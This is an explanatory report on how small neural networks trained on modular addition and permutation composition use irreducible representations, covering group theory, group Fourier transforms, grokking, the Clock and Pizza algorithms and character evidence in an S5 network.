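# Irreducible representations in neural networks trained on group operations: functional modes or localised circuits

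## Groups, irreducible representations and the training task

Small neural networks can learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime, or to compose permutations, from a partly filled table of examples. Both operations define groups, and representation theory, a branch of algebra, describes how any finite group breaks up into elementary pieces called irreducible representations. Since 2023, several research teams have examined trained networks of this kind and found those pieces in the weights, activations and outputs, but they disagree about how the networks use them. The disagreement belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's internals to try to work out how it computes its answers. These networks suit the field because researchers can check an explanation against every possible input.

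### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. Associative means that $(ab)c = a(bc)$. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged. Each element also has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ form a group under addition modulo $p$, called the cyclic group with $p$ elements. Sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 modulo 5 is 3.

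The permutation group $S_3$ consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. Each can be identified by what it does to the row 123. Let $s$ swap the first two places, giving 213, and let $t$ swap the first and last, giving 321. The product $st$ means "do $t$, then $s$", so it turns 123 into 321 and then into 231. The product $ts$ turns 123 into 213 and then into 312, so $st$ and $ts$ differ. A group in which the order never matters is called abelian. Addition modulo $p$ is abelian, but $S_3$ is not, and neither is $S_5$, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects used in most of the permutation research.

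A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The identity and $s$ form a subgroup $H$, which holds the two rearrangements that keep object 3 in third place. Multiplying every element of $H$ by one fixed element on the left gives a left coset, and multiplying on the right gives a right coset. The left cosets split $S_3$ into three pairs, {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {321, 312}, and within each pair object 3 sits in the same place. The right cosets are {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {321, 231}, and within each of these the same object sits in third place. The pattern carries over to larger permutation groups, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it for four objects.

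Replacing each $h$ in $H$ by $ghg^{-1}$, for a fixed element $g$, gives a subgroup conjugate to $H$. Conjugating $H$ by $t$ gives the subgroup that keeps object 1 in place, which consists of the identity and the swap of the last two places. $S_5$ has five subgroups that each keep one object in place. Each has 24 elements, and all five are conjugate.

If a subgroup's only conjugate is itself, its left and right cosets coincide. The even permutations, which can be built from an even number of swaps, form such a subgroup, as does every subgroup of an abelian group. All cosets of a subgroup have the same size, so the size of the subgroup must divide the size of the group. Addition modulo a prime therefore has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group.

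### Representations, irreps and characters

A group representation assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. Machine-learning papers also use "representation" for a network's internal activity, but this report calls that "activations" and uses "representation" only for this assignment of matrices.

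For addition modulo $p$ the natural matrices are rotations of the plane. Pick a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let the element $x$ turn the plane by $k$ times $x/p$ of a full circle:

$$\rho_k(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi k x}{p} & -\sin\frac{2\pi k x}{p} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi k x}{p} & \cos\frac{2\pi k x}{p} \end{pmatrix}$$

With $p = 5$ and $k = 1$, the element 2 is a turn of 144 degrees and the element 4 a turn of 288 degrees. Their matrices multiply, to three decimals, as follows:

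$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.809 & -0.588 \\ 0.588 & -0.809 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.309 & 0.951 \\ -0.951 & 0.309 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.309 & -0.951 \\ 0.951 & 0.309 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is a rotation by 72 degrees, which is the matrix for the element 1. Since 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5, multiplying the matrices for 2 and 4 gives the matrix for their sum.

Some representations contain smaller ones. For example, $S_3$ acts on vectors with three coordinates by shuffling the coordinates, which gives a 3 by 3 matrix for each element. Shuffling doesn't change a vector whose coordinates are all equal, so these vectors form a one-dimensional representation. The remaining part is the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The group acts on this plane by 2 by 2 matrices, and this representation cannot be split further. A representation that cannot be split is called an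 irreducible representation, or irrep. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreps, and each finite group has only finitely many irreps.

$S_5$ has seven irreps. The table below uses the names given in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. As with $S_3$, the standard irrep comes from permuting the coordinates, here five of them, and removing the direction that every permutation leaves fixed.

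| Irrep of $S_5$ | Dimension | Dimension squared |
|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 |
| standard | 4 | 16 |
| standard times sign | 4 | 16 |
| 5d_a | 5 | 25 |
| 5d_b | 5 | 25 |
| 6d | 6 | 36 |
| Total | | 120 |

The squares sum to 120, the number of elements in $S_5$. This equality holds for every finite group if the matrices can have complex entries, and for $S_5$ real entries are enough. The cyclic group of addition modulo $p$, however, has $p$ irreps of dimension 1 over the complex numbers, and most of these pair up into the rotations above over the real numbers. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ describe the same rotation in opposite directions, so for $p = 113$, the modulus in much of the early work, there are 56 distinct frequencies plus the trivial irrep.

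The character of a representation assigns to each group element the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ it equals $2\cos\theta$. For the standard irrep of $S_5$ it equals the number of objects that stay in place minus one, which is 4 at the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for a rearrangement that moves all five. A character takes its largest value at the identity, and $c$ is the product of $a$ and $b$ exactly when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, so the character of $abc^{-1}$ is a crude test of whether $c$ is the right answer. Other elements can share the largest value. The sign character, for example, equals 1 on all 60 even permutations, so on its own it can only halve the list of candidates.

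### The Fourier transform on a group

A function on a group assigns one number to each element, so a function on $S_5$ is a list of 120 numbers. The Fourier transform changes coordinates, expressing the same function as a weighted sum of fixed patterns without losing information.

For the cyclic group the patterns are waves. The ordinary discrete Fourier transform of a list $f(0), \dots, f(n-1)$ is

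$$\hat f(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} f(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/n}$$

and each $\hat f(k)$ measures how much of the wave with frequency $k$ the list contains. The factor $e^{-2\pi i k t/n}$ is the complex irrep with frequency $k$, taken at the inverse of $t$. Replace it with the matrix of any irrep and the formula works for any finite group. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, use, the transform and its inverse are

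$$\hat f(\rho) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} f(g)\,\rho(g^{-1}), \qquad f(g) = \sum_{\rho} d_\rho \,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat f(\rho)\,\rho(g)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of elements and $d_\rho$ the dimension of the irrep $\rho$. Apart from the factor $1/|G|$, which is a matter of convention, the cyclic case gives back the ordinary transform. The new feature is that a coefficient is now a $d_\rho$ by $d_\rho$ matrix instead of a single number.

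Each entry of an irrep's matrix, read as a function of the group element, is one of the patterns. An irrep of dimension $d$ supplies $d^2$ of them, and together they span its irrep subspace. The subspaces of different irreps are at right angles to each other. So the sum in the table above also counts coordinates: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 patterns, exactly enough to describe any list of 120 numbers. (For a rotation of the cyclic group with real numbers, the four matrix entries contain only a cosine and a sine, and the subspace has two dimensions.)

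Every function on a group is a sum of irrep patterns, even a list of random numbers or a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Stander and colleagues point out that one can apply the transform to any part of a network with one entry per group element. Because the transform always produces irreps, finding them in a network is not a discovery.

Finding only a few irreps would be surprising. Chughtai and colleagues note that an irrep of dimension $d$ accounts for about $d^2/|G|$ of a random embedding matrix. For $S_5$, this is 30 per cent for the six-dimensional irrep, 13 per cent for the standard irrep and under 1 per cent for the sign irrep. After training, the standard irrep accounted for 93 per cent of the matrix that embeds the first input in their main network, and the sign irrep accounted for the remaining 7 per cent. In a random matrix, the two together would account for about 14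 per cent.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the same sparsity in a network trained to add modulo 113. Its embedding matrix had appreciable weight at 6 of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used 5 of those. In a random matrix, six frequencies would hold about 11 per cent of the weight. These measurements establish that the weights are sparse, but not what computation the few surviving irreps take part in.

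The mathematics doesn't guarantee this outcome either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that although Fourier patterns can represent modular addition, training won't necessarily find them. A large enough network could also memorise the addition table.

### The task and the network

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the training task in *Grokking*. They gave a network some of the entries in an operation's full table and asked it to fill in the rest, as in a sudoku. The network sees each element as an abstract symbol, never as a number in decimal notation or a permutation written as a row of objects, so it can learn about an element only from how that element combines with others. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is therefore the same problem for the network as adding modulo $p-1$, since the two tables differ only in the names of the symbols.

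The $S_5$ network of Chughtai and colleagues takes two one-hot vectors of length 120, one for each factor. Each vector is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the element. Separate embedding matrices turn the vectors into 256 numbers each, because the order of the factors matters in a non-abelian group. A hidden layer of 128 neurons takes in all 512 numbers. An output matrix, the unembedding, then produces 120 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's answer. Stander and colleagues copied this architecture, so the two teams disagree about the same kind of network. The permutation network in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also embeds two elements of $S_5$ and joins them before a hidden layer, though it reuses its embedding weights at the output.

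Nothing non-linear happens between the one-hot inputs and the hidden layer, so one can multiply the first matrices together and write each neuron very compactly. Neuron $i$ has a number $l_i(a)$ for each left factor and a number $r_i(b)$ for each right factor. It adds the two and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$n_i(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(c) = \sum_i u_i(c)\, n_i(a,b)$$

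Three functions on the group thus describe each neuron. Two of them, $l_i$ and $r_i$, determine its activation on every pair of inputs, and the third, $u_i$, determines how that activation affects the logit of each answer. For $S_5$, the 240 values of $l_i$ and $r_i$ determine the neuron's activations on all 14,400 input pairs. One can take the Fourier transform of $l_i$, $r_i$, $u_i$, the activations or the logits, but sparsity in one of these transforms does not guarantee sparsity in another.

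Published networks vary around this plan. He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring, which makes proofs tractable, and train on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs to test. Nanda and colleagues use a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, which adds four attention heads to move information between positions in the input.

### Weight decay and grokking

Training adjusts the weights step by step to raise the score of the right answer on the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and Chughtai and colleagues trained theirs on 40 per cent of the products in $S_5$. Both added weight decay, which at their settings shrinks every weight by one part in a thousand at each step. Training ran for 40,000 steps on the sums and 250,000 on the products, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks almost to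 zero.

These networks often fit the training pairs early and get the unseen pairs right only much later. Power and colleagues named this grokking. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, accuracy on the training half of the table was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and reached a similar level only after nearly a million. Nanda and colleagues' addition network generalised after about 10,000 steps.

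Studies differ on how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues reported that their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which discourages needlessly large or complex solutions. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay, which they left out to show how late generalisation can begin. That run had 25 times as many steps as those of Nanda and colleagues. In Power and colleagues' other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed to learn $S_5$, compared with most alternatives. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), on addition modulo 97, identifies weight decay as the dominant control and finds that either too much or too little prevents generalisation. Weight decay probably makes grokking faster and more reliable without being strictly necessary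 in every setup.

### Two readings and two kinds of evidence

If a trained network uses only a few irreps, there are two ways to interpret them. Each irrep could be a localised circuit, in which identifiable neurons, heads or subspaces of the weights carry out the computation for that irrep. Alternatively, each irrep could describe a functional mode, which is a pattern across all inputs in how strongly the network responds when its weights shift along a leading direction of training. A single part of the network need not be responsible for that pattern. Xu (2026) argues for the second interpretation in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*.

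Function-level evidence comes only from a network's inputs and outputs, as when Chughtai and colleagues compare the logits on every pair of permutations with the characters of $S_5$. Weight-level evidence comes from the weights and activations, as when they sort hidden neurons by the irrep each one carries. Xu's functional modes share features of both, because the pattern is a function of the inputs but Xu obtains it by shifting attention weights and measuring the change in internal activations.

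The distinction matters because a network's outputs do not determine its weights. For example, doubling a neuron's $l_i$ and $r_i$ and halving its $u_i$ leaves every logit unchanged. This rescaling does not change the mechanism, but two networks could also produce identical logits by quite different mechanisms, and function-level evidence could not tell them apart.

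## Fourier features in networks that add modulo a prime

Addition modulo a prime is the simplest setting for studying how a network uses irreps, because the group has no nontrivial proper subgroups that could support a rival explanation. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a complete algorithm from a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Later papers mostly accept the first and last steps of that algorithm but disagree about the steps in between.

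### Addition as rotation

Frequency $k$ turns the number $a$ into the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. For a handful of frequencies, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos w_k a$, $\sin w_k a$, $\cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. With $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$, this amounts to applying the rotation matrix for $a$ to the point for $b$:

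$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a & -\sin\theta_a\\ \sin\theta_a & \cos\theta_a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix}$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies in use.

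Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. It is also half the character of the rotation representation at frequency $k$, evaluated at $a+b-c$, so the logits are a weighted sum of characters.

Step 3 is easy for a network because, for any given answer $c$, $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are constants that the output weights can store, and the rest is addition. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and a layer of ReLU neurons can only add, scale and set negative values to zero.

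### Why one frequency is not enough

Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 used only frequency 14, with a weight of 1. The right answer would get a logit of 1. The wrong answer 8 places away would get 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full cycle of 113. The right answer would lead by $1 - \cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015. Another frequency would change which wrong answer comes closest but not the size of the lead, because 113 is prime and so every frequency puts some wrong answer one step from a whole number of cycles.

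A second frequency helps because it gives high scores to different wrong answers. At frequency 35, the answer 8 places away scores −0.990, which rules it out. The highest-scoring wrong answer is now 16 places away, where the two waves reach 0.994 and 0.962. The table shows the effect of adding the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network one at a time, with equal weight.

| Frequencies | Distance of closest rival from right answer | Lead of right answer |
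|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 55 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16 | 2.41 |

If one answer's logit leads another's by $L$, that answer is $e^L$ times as probable. The right answer therefore needs a lead of 6.9 to be 1,000 times as probable as the next most probable answer. With frequency 14 alone, the network would have to scale the wave up by a factor of about 4,500 to reach that lead, while with all five frequencies a factor of 2.9 is enough. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it penalises several small waves much less than one huge wave.

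These five frequencies are not special. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each used a different combination of three or four key frequencies.

### Evidence from weights, activations and logits

The first evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from the weights. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last two weight matrices to get each hidden neuron's effect on each logit. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine of each of the five key frequencies, reproduced this matrix with a remainder of under 0.55 per cent of its size. Each pattern corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden activations. Along each direction, a single wave in $a+b$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance over all input pairs. The hidden layer therefore holds the products of step 2, at least approximately, and the output weights use them to compute the logits.

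Individual neurons can also be grouped by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in the activation. The other 79 fit this description less well. In the group for frequency 14, for example, the output weights of the 44 neurons contained almost nothing except that frequency. This grouping is the best evidence in the paper for a localised circuit, because one can list the neurons involved.

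Attention does some of the multiplication. Each head multiplies an attention weight by a vector computed from an embedding, and here the attention weights were also waves in $a$ and $b$. Two of the four heads each produced products at a single frequency, one at 35 and the other at 52. In the remaining two heads the waves cancelled, and together these heads strengthened all five frequencies.

Some ablations changed activations and others changed logits. The unaltered network had a test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with 4.73 for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

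| What they changed | Object | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | activations | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Kept only the ten directions | activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Removed the ten directions | activations | 5.27 |
| Kept only the key frequencies | logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replaced the logits with the five-cosine formula | logits | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

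Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The five-cosine formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits.

The removals are strong evidence that the network depends on these frequencies. The improvements are small in absolute terms, because the loss was already tiny and the network already got almost every sum right. More importantly, none of these ablations tests how the hidden layer computes its products, so a network that did step 2 in some other way could pass all of them.

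Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to look back over training, computing the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits and the loss on the training pairs with them removed. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, it relied increasingly on the key frequencies, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly moved. That loss fell suddenly only in the next phase, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such progress measures, but notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Xu instead derives functional modes from the weight updates made during training.

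### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network performs step 2 in the same way. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both learned embeddings that place the numbers on circles, one circle per frequency. Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm described above the Clock, because it adds angles as on a clock face. They argued that the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

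The Pizza begins by averaging the two embedded points. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction of the midpoint gives half the summed angle, or the point directly opposite when the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, a midpoint falls in. It can do so by doubling the angle, which makes opposite points coincide. The logits then come out as

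$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the Clock formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. When the two points are nearly opposite, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies largely solves this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

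ReLU neurons can double an angle without multiplying anything. The curve $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. Trained networks use more neurons and get a better approximation. Clipping the negative half of a wave adds a component at twice its frequency:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos u) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac12\cos u + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2u - \dots$$

If many neurons have waves that start at different phases around the circle, and the neuron with phase $\varphi$ has an output weight proportional to $\cos 2\varphi$, their weighted sum approximates an integral over all phases. The constant and the original wave cancel, leaving mainly the doubled wave. Zhong and colleagues analysed one such network, which had no attention, and found 44 neurons serving one of its circles. Their weighted sum closely followed $8\cos(2t+2)$, a wave at double the angle.

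Two measurements distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza. The first, distance irrelevance, measures how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same $a-b$. A low score means that $a-b$ largely determines this logit, as the Pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. This is function-level evidence, because it uses only the network's outputs. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares each logit's sensitivity to the first embedding with its sensitivity to the second. The Pizza averages the embeddings, which treats the two inputs alike, so it should score near 100 per cent. The network with fixed attention scored 99 per cent and the ordinary one 33 per cent. This measurement needs access to the embeddings but does not examine the computation that follows them.

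In the most convincing experiment, Zhong and colleagues cut the embedding weights of the fixed-attention network down to a single circle and compared all its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its architecture. As attention was varied gradually from fixed to ordinary, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. One very wide network met the criteria for Pizza even with ordinary attention. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

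The analysis covers only the 34 per cent of one-layer transformers whose embeddings were circular enough, and Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained. They also define the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by a particular circuit, so "Pizza" names a family of mechanisms that share this pattern. They had good reason to define it this way, since they proved that any symmetric sum of such waves in $a$ and $b$ contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$.

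### All neurons of one frequency as a single object

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. They group all the hidden neurons that share a frequency and record their pre-activations (the values before ReLU) for each of the 3,481 input pairs modulo 59. Each pair becomes one point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They mainly measure the shape of the resulting cloud of points.

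Their model of a neuron with frequency $f$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{59} + \varphi^L\right) + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{59} + \varphi^R\right)$$

If the two phases $\varphi^L$ and $\varphi^R$ are equal in every neuron, the cloud is a flat disc made up of the same midpoints that the Pizza starts from. If the phases vary independently, the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and needs four dimensions. A pure Clock would put all pairs with the same sum at the same point, so the cloud would be a thin circle.

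Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance for the frequency they examined. The supposed Clock network also produced a filled disc, with many points near the centre, which counts against the Clock. Two-dimensionality alone would not rule it out, since a circle is also two-dimensional. Only a network that concatenates the two embeddings, instead of adding them or passing them through attention, gave a torus.

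They then recorded which input pair each neuron responds to most strongly, across hundreds of trained networks. With either kind of attention, most neurons peaked at or near $a = b$, as expected if the phases are equal. The statistical distance between the two distributions was at most 0.034, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 between adding and concatenating networks. For deeper networks, they counted the holes in each cloud (one for a circle, none for a disc), layer by layer. Networks with either kind of attention usually had a disc in the first layer, and most later layers had a disc or a circle.

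These results make it hard to maintain that the ordinary network's hidden layer receives a clean Clock, but they don't show that the two networks compute in the same way throughout. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$, it still separated the two kinds of attention fairly well, though not in every case. They also found some neurons in the ordinary networks that carry a product term as well as the two separate waves, and describe attention there as a weak non-linearity.

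The attention formula in Nanda and colleagues' network suggests how both findings can hold. If a head gives $a$ the weight $\frac12 + \delta$ and $b$ the weight $\frac12 - \delta$, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the vectors it combines, its output is

$$\tfrac12(x_a + x_b) + \delta\,(x_a - x_b)$$

The first term is the midpoint of the Pizza. The second contains the products that the Clock requires, because $\delta$ is a wave in $a$ and $b$. The shape of the cloud reflects whichever term has more variance, but a gradient can also reflect the smaller one.

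Nanda and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check of whether their network followed the Pizza formula. If its hidden layer had followed the formula exactly, a plain wave in $a+b$ could have explained at most $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, of the variance along each of the ten directions. They measured 93 to 98 per cent, so the network was doing more than a pure Pizza. "Clock" and "Pizza" are probably better thought of as two ends of a range than as separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have good evidence that the networks share a geometry at the input to the hidden layer, but that measurement is not enough to show that they use the same algorithm.

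### When the textbook formula fits only half the variance

A replication from June 2026 raises a doubt about the end of the algorithm as well. In it, another one-layer transformer learned to add modulo 113, with 99.8 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. Three irrep subspaces held 94 per cent of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared weights), whereas three would hold about 5 per cent in a random matrix. Removing any one of these three dominant subspaces from the embedding raised the test loss by 9 to 17 nats (natural-logarithm units). An increase of 9 nats makes the right answer about 8,000 times less probable on a geometric average. Removing any of the other 53 frequencies raised the loss by at most 0.05 nats.

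These results match the earlier work, but the sum of cosines $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the replication's logits, compared with 95 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' network. Even so, a function of $a+b$ could explain 98 per cent of the variance in the replication's logits.

The 98 per cent means that pairs with the same sum get nearly the same list of 113 logits, whatever that list looks like. The textbook formula also requires the logit for $c$ to depend only on the difference between $c$ and $a+b$. Only about 56 per cent of the variance met this requirement, so adding more frequencies to the formula would barely have improved the fit.

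A small imbalance in the output weights is enough to cause such a shortfall. Suppose that at one frequency the weights on the cosine and sine parts in step 3 are $A$ and $B$ instead of being equal. Writing $\alpha$ for $w_k(a+b)$ and $\gamma$ for $w_k c$, the logit becomes

$$A\cos\alpha\cos\gamma + B\sin\alpha\sin\gamma = \frac{A+B}{2}\cos(\alpha-\gamma) + \frac{A-B}{2}\cos(\alpha+\gamma)$$

With $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, this is $2\cos(\alpha-\gamma) + \cos(\alpha+\gamma)$. For each answer, the logit still depends only on $a+b$, but the textbook term accounts for only 80 per cent of the variance. The rest comes from a mirror-image term that depends on $a+b+c$. The replication found such mirror terms, along with waves at multiples of the key frequencies, which the ReLU neurons generate. About 90 per cent of the unexplained variance was in 18 of 12,769 possible Fourier components, whereas a memorised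 table would have spread it over thousands.

The network can still give the right answer because its textbook terms all peak at the same $c$, while the leftover terms don't share a peak and can partly cancel one another. But the formula fitted one transformer far better than the other, even though the two had similarly sparse embeddings and similar ablation results. So knowing which irreps a network depends on isn't enough to predict the shape of its logits.

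## Irreducible representations in networks that multiply permutations

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether the modular-addition algorithm is a special case of one that works for every finite group. They proposed such an algorithm, called group composition via representations, and looked for it in a network that multiplies permutations of five objects. They found clear evidence of it in the outputs and the weights, but the middle step, in which the hidden layer should multiply two matrices, remained largely unexplained.

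### The algorithm

For an irrep $\rho$ of dimension $d$, the algorithm has three steps.

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the $d$ by $d$ matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights hold $\rho(c^{-1})$ for every possible answer $c$, and give $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$$

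where $\chi_\rho$ is the character of $\rho$. A network that uses several irreps adds up their scores, with some weight on each.

The score peaks at $c = ab$ because the trace of $\rho(g)$ is largest when $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. Repeating any element $g$ of a finite group often enough gives the identity, so some power of $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $\rho(g)$, the factors by which it scales its special directions, must then be complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of $d$ such numbers, so it cannot exceed $d$, and it reaches $d$ only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes $\rho(g)$ the identity matrix. No other answer ties with $c = ab$ if the irrep is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices.

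For the standard irrep of $S_5$, the score is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. The table sorts all 120 answers by how they differ from $ab$. Its last column adds the sign character at two-thirds weight, roughly the proportion in the trained network's logits.

| $c$ differs from $ab$ by | Answers | Standard | Sign | Standard + ⅔ sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
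| nothing | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.67 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1.33 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| a cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.67 |
| a cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| a cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer scores 2 higher than the ten closest wrong answers. The sign irrep cannot identify a single answer, but it lowers the scores of all ten wrong answers, which increases the margin to 3.

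Modular addition is the case where the matrices are rotations, and the score is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, twice the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' formula. With one frequency modulo 113, the right answer leads by only 0.15 per cent of its own score, compared with 50 per cent for the standard irrep of $S_5$. This larger margin helps to explain how a permutation network can work with so few irreps.

The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part for ReLU neurons, as it is in modular addition, and this task requires more multiplications. Each of the 16 entries in a product of two 4 by 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the full product takes 64 multiplications.

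### Two characters in the logits

Under the algorithm, the logits should be sums of characters, which one can check from inputs and outputs alone. Chughtai and colleagues took the logits for all 120 answers on all 14,400 input pairs, about 1.7 million numbers, and correlated them with each character. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the rest. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added to show that the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance.

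The formula accounts for 85 per cent of the logits with only two adjustable weights. Replacing the logits with the formula cut the test loss by 70 per cent, so the network can get its answers right without the other 15 per cent.

All of this evidence is about the function the network computes. If a network's logits rise with the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, they would correlate with the standard character whether or not the network multiplies matrices to compute them.

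### Irreps in the weights and activations

Both embedding matrices had rank 17, meaning 17 independent directions, out of a possible 120. Sixteen of these directions span the subspace of the standard irrep, one belongs to the sign irrep, and nothing measurable lies outside them. The output matrix fits these two irreps slightly less closely, with 84.5 per cent of its variance in the standard irrep's subspace, 9.6 per cent in the sign irrep's and 6.0 per cent elsewhere.

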